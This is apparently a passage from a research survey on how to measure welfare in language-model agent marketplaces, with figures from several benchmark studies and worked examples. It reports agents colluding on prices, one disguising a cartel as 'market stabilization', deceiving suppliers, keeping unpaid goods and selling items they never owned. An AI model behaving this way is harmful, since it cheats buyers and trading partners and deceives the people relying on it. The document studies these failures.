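A model that starts a cartel can still score poorly. In the five Arena runs described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices, and it finished last. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing illegal and unethical but later considered presenting an agreement as "market stabilization".

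Newer models do not always collude under this scoring. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among those three models in September, although all three deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games with an average balance of $10,530. One cannot tell from the balance alone how much came from good management, high prices or suppliers' losses, such as when GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

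Li and colleagues studied 2,583 emails from 20 Arena runs with 13 models. They classified 12.6% as misaligned, meaning that the email contained a threat, manipulation, a false claim or an attempt to fix prices. Collusion made up about a fifth of these, or roughly 2.6% of all emails. They count a proposal to fix prices as collusion even if no price changes afterward, much as antitrust law treats a price-fixing agreement between competitors as a violation in itself.

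Their count measures how agents behave, not how much customers lose. A cartel proposal that every rival ignores adds one to the count but does not harm customers. The raw-history agents in the Munich experiments sent no emails, so they would add nothing to the count, but they left consumers with 15% of the surplus.

### Who pays when some buyers have assistants

Buyers' agents can also change how a market divides its surplus. An assistant that helps its user avoid a fee saves that user money, but the seller may then raise prices for everyone. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) tested this in a simulated car rental market with 200 renters and six sellers, all played by language models. Half of the renters received an assistant, and a separate group, a tenth of the population, never did.

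A rental costs the seller $80 a day, but the advertised rate is about $70. Sellers make up the difference with two fees. They charge up to $15 if the car comes back without enough fuel, and up to $12 for a pre-selected add-on unless the renter cancels it online before a deadline. An assistant can cancel the add-on but cannot refuel the car.

Economic theory predicts that when assisted renters stop paying for the add-on, sellers will raise the daily rate to make up the lost revenue. Renters without assistants would then pay both the higher rate and the add-on fee. Huang and Xiao used a simulation with fixed rules in place of the language models to forecast that these renters would spend $3.60 more per day.

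They then ran 30 markets with language models, each in several versions with the same renters and random events. The versions differed in whether there were assistants and whether sellers could adapt their prices and fees. Comparing the versions separates the direct effect of the assistants from the effect of the sellers' response.

| Change in spending per renter-day | Result |
|---|---|
| Assisted renters, sellers cannot adapt | −$13.70 |
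| Assisted renters, sellers adapt | −$8.70 |
| Renters without assistants, sellers adapt | +$0.40 (95% interval: −$0.60 to +$1.30) |

Sellers took back about a third of the savings. They raised the daily rate by $4.40 but also lowered their fees, and some dropped them entirely. When a seller drops a fee, renters without assistants stop paying it too, which helps explain why the forecast was wrong.

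The result for renters without assistants is less certain than the average suggests. They spent $1.71 more per day in the first ten markets, with an interval that just excluded zero, and $0.28 less in the next twenty, with an interval that included zero. Across seven versions of the experiment, the result ranged from an extra cost of $5.60 to a saving of $4.70. Renters without assistants generally did worse where sellers had relied more on fees to begin with.

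The $8.70 saving combines a transfer and a real gain. About $5.00 came from lower bills, which is money the sellers lost. The other $3.70 came from completed bookings. Without assistants, these renters failed to secure a car on about 15% of days and paid $120 for taxis instead. Replacing a $120 taxi day with a car that costs $80 to provide adds $40 to total surplus, if the taxi fare reflects the taxi's cost. Only the completed bookings would add to total surplus, although users also benefit from the lower bills.

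The amounts probably don't carry over to human renters. The simulated renters read the rental terms on 82.5% of days, while field studies find that at most 1% of shoppers open such terms. The simulated renters also failed to book cars for reasons that may be specific to language models.

### Should an evaluation consider who gains?

A defender of total surplus would say that the measure should stay the same when a price rise moves $400 from buyers to sellers. Buyers are not always poorer than sellers. The 100 buyers could be hospital chains and the sellers small family firms. Taxes and benefits can take account of people's incomes, whereas a price treats everyone on the same side of a market alike. According to this argument, markets should make the total as large as possible, and governments should decide how to share it. People also take part in many markets, so someone who loses in one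 may gain in another.

The argument depends on someone correcting the distribution. A company that runs a marketplace for agents cannot change its customers' taxes. Taxes depend mainly on income, while the losses here can depend on which agent a person uses. Two people with equal incomes owe the same tax even if one's agent pays $5 for an item and the other's pays $9. Losses won't even out across markets if the same people always have the weaker agents. Anthropic found price gaps between stronger and weaker agents in Project Deal.

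Huang and Xiao argue for evaluating assistants across the whole market, including people who don't use them. The Munich team wants regulators and platforms to examine the prices of individual transactions, because an average price doesn't show how the sellers arrived at it.

The disagreement affects how researchers should rank the results more than what they should report. They can report buyers' and sellers' surplus separately without taking a view on which matters more. This usually takes little extra work, since the experimenter already knows the reservation prices. A government that wants to compensate buyers also has to know how much they lost.

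Even someone who cares only about total surplus has a reason to look at how it is divided. The cartel in the first example leaves total surplus unchanged only because every buyer values the item at $10. An agent that learned to charge $9 in that market might do the same in one where half the buyers value the item at $8. Those buyers would stop buying, and total surplus would fall from $500 to $300.

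As Hicks pointed out, ranking the outcomes requires a judgment about how to weight buyers' gains against sellers' gains. With equal weights, prices of $5 and $9 both score 600. If buyers' gains count double, the $5 price scores 1,100 and the $9 price scores 700.

### Measuring the trade-off directly

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of how agents themselves weigh total surplus against equality. An agent allocates tasks and has to consider both how much surplus it creates and how evenly it distributes it. Fish and colleagues call this a litmus test rather than a benchmark because no score is objectively correct.

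Suppose one allocation gives two people gains of $70 and $30, and another gives them $40 each. An agent that chooses the equal allocation gives up $20 of total surplus. This choice would count as a mistake in a benchmark that scored only the total, but in the litmus test it is evidence of the agent's priorities.

GPT-4o favored equality more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Both models could pursue either goal effectively when told to consider only that goal, so the difference probably reflects their priorities rather than a lack of ability. Both models are now old, but researchers can apply the same method to newer ones.

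Another litmus test in *EconEvals* measures how far agents collude when they set prices against one another. The more patient models tended to collude more. Theory predicts this, because a patient seller gives more weight to future profits from high prices than to the immediate gain from undercutting. The evidence is weak because it comes from only three models.

Researchers who apply an equality measure to a market must decide whose gains to compare. In the first example, the split between the buyers' total gains and the sellers' total gains is equally uneven at prices of $5 and $9, but the comparison changes for individual principals. With two sellers, a price of $5 gives each buyer $5 and each seller $50, while a price of $9 gives each buyer $1 and each seller $250.

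## Costs and harms that the total leaves out

Reporting buyers' and sellers' surplus separately still leaves out some costs and harms. The formula *b* − *s* assumes that reaching a deal takes no time, that the agents cost nothing to run, that the deal affects nobody else, and that the buyer receives what the seller promised. Several studies drop one of these assumptions and change the formula to match.

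### Delay

A deal is usually worth less the longer it takes. Economists express this with a discount factor, written δ, which is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps for each round of waiting. If δ is 0.9, a payoff counts in full in the first round, at 90% in the second and at 81% in the third. The buyer and the seller can have different factors, so a deal reached in round *t* is worth

δ<sub>b</sub><sup>*t*−1</sup> × (*b* − *p*) + δ<sub>s</sub><sup>*t*−1</sup> × (*p* − *s*)

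If the buyer and seller have the same discount factor, the price still cancels out of the total. When the $10 buyer and the $1 seller from the example market agree in the third round and both have a factor of 0.9, their $9 of surplus shrinks to $7.29 at any price. If their factors differ, the discounted total is higher when the price gives more of the surplus to the side with the higher factor. With a factor of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, a third-round deal is worth $2.09 at a price of $2 and $6.64 at a price of $9.

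*When LLM Agents Negotiate* applies this formula to supply chains. A retailer and a supplier negotiate over a quantity and a total payment. Only the retailer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. Each unit costs the supplier $30 to make and sells to consumers for $60. The main experiment consisted of 2,160 negotiations of up to ten rounds each. In these, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with a copy of itself. Both agents knew both discount factors.

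The agents agreed in 98.9% of the negotiations and realized 95.4% of the possible surplus before discounting, but only 66.2% after it. For comparison, the study calculates a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy and draws the right conclusions from the other's offers. Players in that equilibrium would realize 96.4% after discounting because they would settle in 1.25 rounds on average, while the agents took 2.98.

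| Discount factors (buyer, seller) | Agents' average rounds | Surplus before discounting | Surplus after discounting | Benchmark after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 3.39 | 95.2% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
| 0.7, 0.9 | 3.09 | 96.1% | 63.8% | 96.1% |
| 0.4, 0.9 | 2.63 | 95.0% | 61.2% | 95.4% |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 2.82 | 95.5% | 65.3% | 96.7% |

The size of the loss depends on the discount factor. If we count only the rounds beyond the benchmark's 1.25 rounds, delay removes about 2% of the surplus at a factor of 0.99, about 20% at 0.9 and about 48% at 0.7. A round between two language models takes seconds, and few principals lose 10% of a deal's value in that time, so the study treats its discounted figure as a stress test. A steep discount is more realistic if a manager has to approve every offer or if the goods spoil.

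Discounting also reorders the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max both realized 98.7% of the surplus before discounting. Afterward, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest figure of the nine models, 79.3%, and Qwen3-Max had the lowest, 50.8%. Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds on average, compared with 2.45 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of the gap may come from how Qwen3-Max divided the gains, because its buyers kept 91% and the buyer was the less patient side in two of the four settings. With a discount factor close to 1, the two models would be nearly tied.

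The discount factor in an agent's instructions can also differ from how much its principal actually loses by waiting. When the researchers removed discounting from the instructions, negotiations lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, with no measurable change in undiscounted surplus. In another test, the principal's true factor was 0.9, and five of the nine models earned more for the buyer when their instructions gave a lower one. An evaluator should therefore use the principal's true discount factor, even if the agent was given a different one.

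### The price of thinking

Running an agent costs money, and haggling can cost more than the surplus it creates. If an agent spends $0.50 on computation to talk a price down by $2, its principal gains $1.50 and the seller loses $2, so total surplus falls by $0.50.

In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) builds this cost into a simulated subscription market. Two sellers offer contracts with setup fees, usage allowances, excess charges and conditional credits. Each seller chooses a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and one of three descriptions of its contract. The descriptions all state the same terms, but the most complex one requires the reader to convert units. The buyer's agent, which runs on the small model Qwen3-8B, picks one contract or neither.

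For a contract that is worth *v* to the buyer, costs the seller *c* to supply and requires a total payment of *P*, the equations are

consumer surplus = *v* − *P* − *λK*

profit of the seller who makes the sale = *P* − *c* − *κk*

total surplus = *v* − *c* − *λK* − *κ*(*k*<sub>1</sub> + *k*<sub>2</sub>)

*K* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the agent writes, plus a tenth of the number it reads. *k* is 0, 1 or 2 depending on how complex the seller's description is, and a seller bears the cost of its description even without a sale. Ning sets *λ* at 0.001 and *κ* at 0.05 in the simulation's own currency. Suppose the agent reads 2,000 tokens, writes 500, and buys a contract with *v* = 300 and *c* = 200 from one of two sellers whose complexity levels are 1 and 2. The agent's computation costs 0.70 and the two descriptions cost 0.15. The payment cancels as usual, so the total surplus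 is 99.15.

At these rates, the cost of computation hardly affects the results. Subtracting it lowers average consumer surplus from 31.90 to 31.43 for one version of the buyer's agent and from 26.89 to 26.47 for another. The cost would matter more for an agent that spends hours on a small purchase.

### Where accuracy and welfare part

Ning's larger result concerns accuracy, meaning how often the agent picks the best option. Accuracy doesn't measure how large the mistakes are. Suppose three options would leave a buyer with 100, 99 and 0. An agent that picks the best option 90% of the time and the worst otherwise earns the buyer 90 on average. One that picks the best only 80% of the time, but otherwise takes the 99, earns the buyer 99.8 on average.

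A second reason is that sellers adjust their prices to buyers' mistakes. Ning tested four versions of the agent. Two worked unaided, one limited to 256 reasoning tokens and the other to 1,024. The calculator version wrote a formula for each contract's total payment, and software then calculated the totals and chose the better deal. The disclosure version received the correct totals and chose for itself.

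| Buyer's agent | Accuracy | Consumer surplus, all seller choices equally likely | Consumer surplus after sellers respond | Sellers' profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, 256 tokens | 33.0% | −2.39 | −31.00 | 89.75 | 58.75 |
| Unaided, 1,024 tokens | 57.9% | 15.30 | −1.12 | 53.29 | 52.17 |
| Calculator | 84.0% | 31.90 | 32.92 | 49.43 | 82.34 |
| Disclosure | 68.6% | 26.89 | 53.06 | 34.92 | 87.98 |

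The second column of figures leaves out the cost of computation, and the last three include it. To find the sellers' response, Ning looked for combinations of markups and descriptions from which neither seller could profit by deviating, and reported the one worst for buyers.

The calculator version chooses better from a fixed set of offers, in both accuracy and surplus. But sellers facing it can sustain a markup of 4, while those facing the disclosure version charge no markup. The calculator's remaining mistakes help explain why. In one case, the first contract cost 166.8 and was worth 288 to the buyer, and the second cost 288 and was worth 348. The agent's formulas left out some of the charges and gave costs of 129 and 162. The software therefore chose the second contract, which left the buyer with 60 instead of 121.2.

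Consumers gain 20.14 more with disclosure than with the calculator, but most of that comes out of sellers' profits, so total surplus is only 5.64 higher. In the two unaided versions, total surplus is higher with 256 tokens of reasoning than with 1,024, even though buyers lose an average of 31 with 256 tokens and only about 1 with 1,024.

The advantage of disclosure is uncertain. When Ning fixed the sellers' behavior using 32 market scenarios and tested it on 16 others, consumers gained 25.51 more with disclosure (95% interval 10.69 to 42.08). Recalculating the sellers' response for resampled sets of scenarios gave a range from −13.32 to 33.77, which includes zero. The study used one small model and only three markups.

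The simulation also leaves out the cost of reading and checking every contract, which a real service would have to do to supply the correct totals. If this work cost more than 5.64 per decision, the advantage in total surplus would disappear. Consumers would lose their own advantage if they had to pay more than 20.14 per decision.

### Harm to people outside the deal

Two traders can both gain from a deal that makes society worse off. Say a hospital would sell a set of patient records for $40,000 or more, and an AI company would pay up to $100,000. At a price of $70,000, each gains $30,000. If the sale exposes patients to an expected $90,000 of harm, for example because someone could work out whose records they are, welfare falls by $30,000. The corrected formula subtracts the harm *h* from each deal's gains:

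welfare = sum of (*b* − *s* − *h*) over all deals

In a market with ten of these sales and ten harmless ones with the same reservation prices, the traders' payoffs add up to $1,200,000, but welfare is only $300,000. If the agents refused the harmful deals, their payoffs would fall to $600,000 and welfare would rise to $600,000. Agents trained on the traders' combined payoffs would learn to make the harmful deals, because refusing them would halve their score.

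The law can make traders account for the harm. If the company has to compensate patients, the most it would pay for the records drops from $100,000 to $10,000, and the sale does not happen. But if safeguards costing $15,000 would reduce the expected harm to $10,000, the company would pay up to $75,000, and the sale would add $35,000 to welfare. If the hospital were liable instead and could not control the company's safeguards, it would demand at least $130,000, and this worthwhile sale would not happen.

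Zhang and Zhu compare such rules in a simulated Chinese data market, where hospitals sell to AI companies across a map of 14,526 cells. The traders follow rules that the researchers drew from fieldwork, and enforcement becomes stricter where there is more trade. When the buyer was liable, more traders took part and welfare was highest. Requiring patients' consent or exempting anonymized data did not increase trade. Zhang and Zhu's explanation is similar to the one in the example above, that the buyer controls what happens to the data after the sale.

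Once a company has to pay for the harm, the formula should no longer subtract it, because the company's reservation price already reflects that cost.

The ranking of legal rules depends on how the model values harm and on its traders' preferences. Because data sales are mostly secret, Zhang and Zhu estimated those preferences by having language models answer thousands of choice questions. The results are a reason to study buyer liability further, but they are weak evidence about how real hospitals would respond.

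### Selling one thing and delivering another

Total surplus often doesn't reflect fraud, even though fraud harms a party to the deal. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online market, TruthMarketTwin, whose payoffs show why. Sellers know whether an item is high or low quality, but buyers find out only after paying. The platform sets one price for items advertised as high quality and a lower one for the rest.

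Sellers in one version of the market can back a claim with a deposit, which Lei and colleagues call a warrant. The deposit for a claim of high quality is $8. A buyer who receives something worse can pay $1 to challenge the seller and collect the deposit. The table gives the payoffs from selling the same low-quality item in three ways.

| Sale of a low-quality item | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff | Total surplus |
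|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised honestly | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Advertised as high quality | $6 | −$4 | $2 |
| Advertised as high quality, and the buyer collects the deposit | −$2 | $3 | $1 |

The honest sale and the fraudulent one have the same total, because the lie changes only the price. By this measure, catching the fraud makes the outcome worse, because the challenge costs $1. These totals assume that the software uses the item's true quality. If it credited the buyer with the value of the advertised item instead, the fraudulent sale would show a surplus of more than $6.

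Deals that lose money for one side through simple error have little effect on the total either. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, about 6.5% of the deals left one side with a loss, and nearly all of these involved GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5-14B. The agents fell 4.56 percentage points short of the largest possible surplus, and the loss-making deals account for only 0.56 of those points.

Fraud reduces total surplus when it drives out honest trade. Lei and colleagues ran their market five times with deposits and five times with only buyers' ratings to discipline sellers, using GPT-4o for every agent. The table shows the averages per run.

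| Measure | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 357 | 462 |
| Fraudulent sales | 46 | 14 |
| Buyers' combined payoff | $776 | $1,485 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |

With deposits, sellers offered more high-quality goods and buyers bought more. Trade volume, total surplus and the number of fraudulent sales all improved, so someone looking only at volume would have chosen the better rule. The deposits worked less well when sellers received messages about a price war. Fraudulent sales then averaged 8.0 per run with deposits and 9.8 without them, a difference within the variation between runs.

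### Completed deals that fail an audit

Volume was a poorer guide in *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a market for second-hand goods with 100 agents. The simulation was run three times, for 30 simulated days each. One language model played all the agents in each run, with a different model each time. The platform counts a deal as complete once both sides confirm it, whatever the buyer received.

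Wang and colleagues check the records for six kinds of failure:

- overstating an item's condition
- listing an item the seller does not own
- promising one item to several buyers
- confirming a deal before inspection or delivery
- asking for or revealing personal information, or moving a deal off the platform
- making false claims about one's reputation

They also audit the completed deals. They cancel a sale if the buyer had inspected the item and it was missing or in worse condition than advertised, assuming that a real buyer would have refused it. In the three markets, 75% to 83% of agreed deals ended as completed sales. But 32% to 54% of all agreed deals were completed sales that involved at least one of the six failures, even though agents were instructed to be truthful and to sell only what they owned.

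The researchers then continued each market for seven days with a different model controlling 20 of the agents. They tested five models under three sets of instructions, and the table combines the results for all five.

| Measure | Ordinary instructions | With sales targets and deadlines | With instructions to exploit other traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed deals | 1,457 | 1,921 | 1,635 |
| Completed according to the platform | 1,257 | 1,663 | 1,350 |
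| Completed after the audit | 1,025 | 1,390 | 913 |
| Sellers' deals completed with a missing or overstated item | 15.4% | 13.8% | 33.4% |
| Attempts to promise one item to several buyers | 71 | 107 | 116 |

When agents were instructed to exploit others, the platform recorded more completed deals than before, but the number that passed the audit fell by 11%. The share of agreed deals that the platform recorded as completed fell only from 86% to 83%, while the share that passed the audit fell from 70% to 56%. GPT-5.4 changed the most, with more than half of its agreed sales ending with a missing or overstated item, up from 14%.

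Deadlines had a more mixed effect. Agents made 50% more attempts to sell the same item twice, but audited completions rose by 36%, and the share of sales with a missing or overstated item did not increase. Most of the additional trade was sound by this standard, so the higher deal count was fairly informative.

One seller, run by GPT-OSS-120B, advertised a vacuum cleaner it had never owned and accepted an offer of $150. If the buyer would have paid $200 for a real one, software that counted the listing as genuine would record a surplus of $200. The correct total is zero, because the buyer would lose the $150 that the seller gained. The total would also be zero if they had never met, so even the correct total does not count the theft as a harm.

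Earnings are misleading too. When the tested agents were instructed to exploit others, their average weekly earnings rose from $20.19 to $32.80, mostly from selling goods they never had. After the audit, the averages were $17.65 without those instructions and $18.18 with them, a difference well within the margin of error. The pre-audit increase also depends on how the researchers handled a few items with implausibly high recorded costs.

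The audit is a judgment about what buyers should have noticed. The simulation's inspection tool usually repeated the seller's claim about an item's condition, so the simulated buyers had little chance to discover the problem. Real buyers might catch more, but they would also have to deal with returns and disputes, which the simulation leaves out. The failure counts show how often agents misbehave but give little indication of how much harm results, because a photo that reveals a house number and the sale of a nonexistent phone each count as one failure.

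### One seller with many names

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, study a Sybil attack, in which one dishonest seller poses as several. In their used-car market, 12 buyers deal with 12 apparent sellers, and a single agent controls 3, 6 or 9 of those sellers. All its cars are in poor condition, but it advertises them as better. When an identity's rating falls below 0.3, the agent retires it and starts a new one with a rating of 0.8. A poor car is worth $5,000 to buyers, so a buyer who pays $45,000 for one described as mint loses $40,000.

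As the number of false identities rose from 3 to 9, bids fell from about 10 per round to 6. The fraudulent seller's share of revenue rose from under 5% to between 10% and 17%, depending on the buyers' model. That share was still small given that false identities made up three quarters of the sellers, so buyers were avoiding most of the bad listings. Bids fell partly because of this caution and partly because only three honest sellers were left.

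Karten and colleagues told buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller rating before bidding. When the fraudulent seller used six false identities, these instructions cut its revenue share by about 30% and raised buyers' combined payoff from deeply negative to nearly zero. The number of bids stayed about the same, so volume did not reflect the improvement.

### A single score for everything

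Karten and colleagues combine several of these concerns in an Economic Alignment Score. It also covers a second market, in which five firms sell the same product and may undercut one another until they go bankrupt. The formula is

score = ¼ × [(1 − *B*)(1 − *V*) + *D*(1 − *F*) + *M* + *P*]

The first part measures stability, where *B* is the share of firms that go bankrupt and *V* is how much prices fluctuate. The second measures integrity, where *D* is how often buyers detect false sellers and *F* is how often they buy from them. The third is the market survival rate, *M*, and the fourth is the agent's profit, *P*. Each part has a weight of one quarter and is scaled so that the best agent tested gets full marks.

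This improves on a deal count because an agent now loses integrity points when it buys from false sellers. But it can make up those points elsewhere. The table compares two invented agents.

| Agent | Stability | Integrity | Survival | Profit | Score with equal weights | Score if integrity counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

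With equal weights, A ranks first because its higher profit outweighs its poor record on fraud, but B ranks first if integrity counts for half and the other parts for a sixth each. The experiments cannot determine which weights are right. Discounting for delay or subtracting the cost of computation also requires choosing numbers, but people can check those numbers against a delivery date or a bill, and they have no comparable way to check the value of a quarter of a point of integrity.

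Adding a new model can also change the scores of the old ones because of the scaling, a problem Karten and colleagues acknowledge. If a third agent earned twice A's profit, A's profit mark would fall to 0.5 and B's to 0.2. With equal weights, their scores would become 0.725 and 0.75, so B would overtake A even though neither had changed its behavior.

The score also leaves out consumer surplus. Karten and colleagues label the survival rate "welfare", but a market can survive while its firms overcharge customers. The cartel that raised its price from $5 to $9 would get the maximum score if prices were steady, no firm failed and nobody committed fraud. At $5, the same firms would earn a fifth of the profit and score 0.80.

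Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to keep markets stable and to avoid false sellers. Its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of 20 models, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.60 and GPT-5.4 at 0.38. The other models had no such training, so the ranking is weak evidence of which of them would do best with it. Some of the improvement clearly helped other firms, since competitors without the training survived 68% of the time in the five-firm market, up from 0%. Prices there settled at about $2 for a product that cost $1 to supply, and the score does not measure whether that was a good price for buyers.

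## Baselines for judging a surplus figure

An allocative efficiency of 80% is good or poor depending on how much surplus careless trading would have produced in the same market and how much anyone could realistically have produced. In the example with straight-line demand, even a monopolist reached 75%. Some benchmarks already include such reference points. TERMS-Bench has its fixed-concession rules and its oracle, and Magentic Marketplace has four simple ways of choosing a business. Those measure one side's gains, so the total surplus of a whole market needs its own lower and upper reference points.

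### Random pairing as a floor

Suppose that software pairs the four buyers and four sellers of the example market at random, and the agents never compare partners. Each pair settles on a price and trades if there is a price at which neither side loses money.

Each buyer meets each seller with a probability of one quarter. The expected total surplus is therefore a quarter of the gains in all 16 possible pairs, with losing pairs counted as zero:

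(24 + 16 + 9 + 4) ÷ 4 = 13.25

The numbers in brackets are the sums for the $10, $8, $6 and $4 buyers. Thirteen of the 16 pairs can trade, so the average number of deals is 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25. Random pairing produces 88% of the largest possible surplus, which is $15. This figure and the other random-pairing figures and rescaled scores below are original calculations, not results from published studies.

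A rescaled score shows how far a market gets from this floor toward the maximum:

rescaled score = (realized surplus − random surplus) ÷ (largest possible surplus − random surplus)

The rescaled score is zero for a market that matches random pairing and 100% for one that reaches the maximum. A total surplus of $14 has a raw efficiency of 93%, but its rescaled score is only 0.75 ÷ 1.75 = 43%. The four-deal outcome, worth $12, scores −71%.

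Chance has a large effect in a market this small. Of the 24 possible pairings, six produce the full $15, two produce $14, eight produce $13 and eight produce $12. A random pairing therefore has a one-in-three chance of producing at least $14, so a researcher would need many runs to show that agents had done better than chance. The floor is also only $1.75 below the maximum, so each extra dollar of surplus raises the score by 57 percentage points.

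The floor is lower in most larger markets. If *n* buyers and *n* sellers have values and costs spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, a random pair gains 1/6 on average, counting refusals as zero, so *n* pairs gain *n*/6. In the best outcome, the items end up with the *n* people who value them most, and the gain averages *n*²/(4*n* + 2). Dividing one by the other gives

random pairing's share of the maximum = (2*n* + 1) ÷ (3*n*)

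Letting people trade whenever both gain yields 100% of the possible surplus for a single pair, which has no choice of partners, 75% for four pairs, and close to 67% for a hundred. In a large market of this kind, only the remaining third or so depends on who trades with whom.

### The same number of deals at random

Another comparison shows whether the agents picked the right deals, given how many they made. In the example market, buyers value the item at $7 on average and sellers' costs average $4. If software forced randomly chosen buyers and sellers to trade, each deal would add $3 to total surplus on average, counting the deals that reduce it.

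| Buyers and sellers who trade | Deals | Total surplus | Raw efficiency | Rescaled score | Same number of forced random deals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $8 with $1 and $3 | 2 | $14 | 93% | 43% | $6 | $8 |
| $10, $8 and $6 with $1, $3 and $5 | 3 | $15 | 100% | 100% | $9 | $6 |
| All eight traders | 4 | $12 | 80% | −71% | $12 | $0 |

The four-deal outcome is no evidence of skill in choosing who trades, because everyone traded. Agents that accepted any offer would also have produced the $12.

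This difference is useful for diagnosis but would make a bad target. It is larger for two deals than for three, because the third deal adds $1 of surplus and the comparison subtracts $3 for it. A developer who trained agents to maximize it would teach them to skip a deal that benefits both sides. The rescaled score doesn't have this problem within one market, since it rises whenever total surplus does.

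### Two published markets against the floor

*Artificial Institutions* lists its values and costs, so the same calculations are possible. Its buyers value the item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and its sellers' costs are 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible surplus is 120. If buyers and sellers were paired at random and traded only when the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost, they would make 3.25 deals on average and produce a surplus of 101.25, or 84.4% of the maximum. A deal forced between a random buyer and seller would add 21.25 on average.

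*Artificial Institutions* ran this market with four models from 2025 under five trading rules. The rules were the call market, two kinds of posted prices, a double auction in which each agent acts once per period, and bilateral bargaining, in which the software pairs traders at random and each side names one price.

| Trading rule | Raw efficiency | Rescaled score | Deals per period | Surplus per deal |
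|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 27% | 2.55 | 41.7 |
| Double auction | 71.5% | −82% | 2.42 | 35.5 |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% | −114% | 1.52 | 52.5 |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% | −116% | 1.41 | 56.3 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | −179% | 1.91 | 35.4 |

Only the call market beats the floor. But agents under every rule made deals worth far more than 21.25 each (last column), so poor selection was not the problem. With posted prices, the average deal was worth more than the 40 per deal in the best outcome, but the agents made half as many deals as they should have.

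For bilateral bargaining, 84.4% is a ceiling because the software chose the pairs, so agents could do no better than close every deal that had something to gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash realized 81.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 33.2%. The models fell short of the ceiling entirely because agents named prices that did not overlap.

The double auction in Struski and colleagues' study has 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with reservation prices from $0.75 to $3.25. The largest possible surplus is $7.50 per round, and random pairing would produce $5.00, or 67% of that maximum. Averaged over five rounds, GPT-5.4 realized 53% of the maximum, Gemini 3.1 Pro 70% and GPT-5.4 mini 87%. On a scale where random pairing is 0% and the maximum is 100%, their scores are −41%, 9% and 60%.

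GPT-5.4 fell below the floor because its agents traded too slowly. They mostly improved on the best standing offer one cent at a time and waited for the gap between bids and asks to close almost completely. Each round ended after 300 turns, so they made about three deals on average, when five could have produced a gain. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a longer round might have produced more trade, but they argue that slowness is itself a drawback because the market stays inefficient until it settles.

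### Traders with no intelligence

Random pairing assumes that two agents who can both gain will always agree on a price. An older baseline, from *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993), drops that assumption. It replaces the human traders in a double auction with programs that submit random bids and asks.

In this kind of auction, traders can post a bid or an ask at any time, and a deal happens when a bid meets an ask. Some of the programs could name any price, even one that would lose them money. Others, the zero-intelligence traders proper, drew only from prices at which they could not lose. Neither kind remembered anything or tried to make a profit. Gode and Sunder ran both, and groups of people, in five markets with different values and costs. Niu and Parsons (2009), in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, reprint the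 average efficiencies:

| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 48.8% | 86.0% |
| Random, losses ruled out | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| People | 99.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 90.2% |

Zero-intelligence traders matched people's efficiency in four markets and exceeded it by 7 percentage points in the fifth. Programs that did not avoid losses still reached 90% in two of the markets. A raw efficiency of 90% can therefore tell us almost nothing about how well agents trade, and even 98% need not be evidence of clever trading.

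Even when bids and asks are random, the traders with the most to gain tend to trade with each other first. Suppose that in the example market, buyers bid at random between zero and their value, and sellers ask at random between their cost and $10. In a single attempt, the $10 buyer and the $1 seller agree 45% of the time, the $10 buyer and the $7 seller 15%, and the $6 buyer and the $5 seller less than 2%. The $4 buyer and the $7 seller never agree. Traders who reach a deal leave the market, and the rest keep trying.

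### How far the result reaches

Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its rules and depends little on the traders' motives or intelligence. Critics have narrowed this claim.

Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, by Gjerstad and Shachat, objects that no real market could impose it, because the organizers do not know what an item is worth to each buyer. Traders themselves refuse losses, and the drop to 48.8% when they don't shows how much depends on their behavior. Among studies of language models, the software in *Artificial Institutions* corrects any bid above the buyer's value, so a fair random baseline for that study would also rule out losses. The software of Struski and colleagues lets agents lose money, so a researcher could run random traders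 with and without the ban to see how much of an agent's performance comes from respecting its limit.

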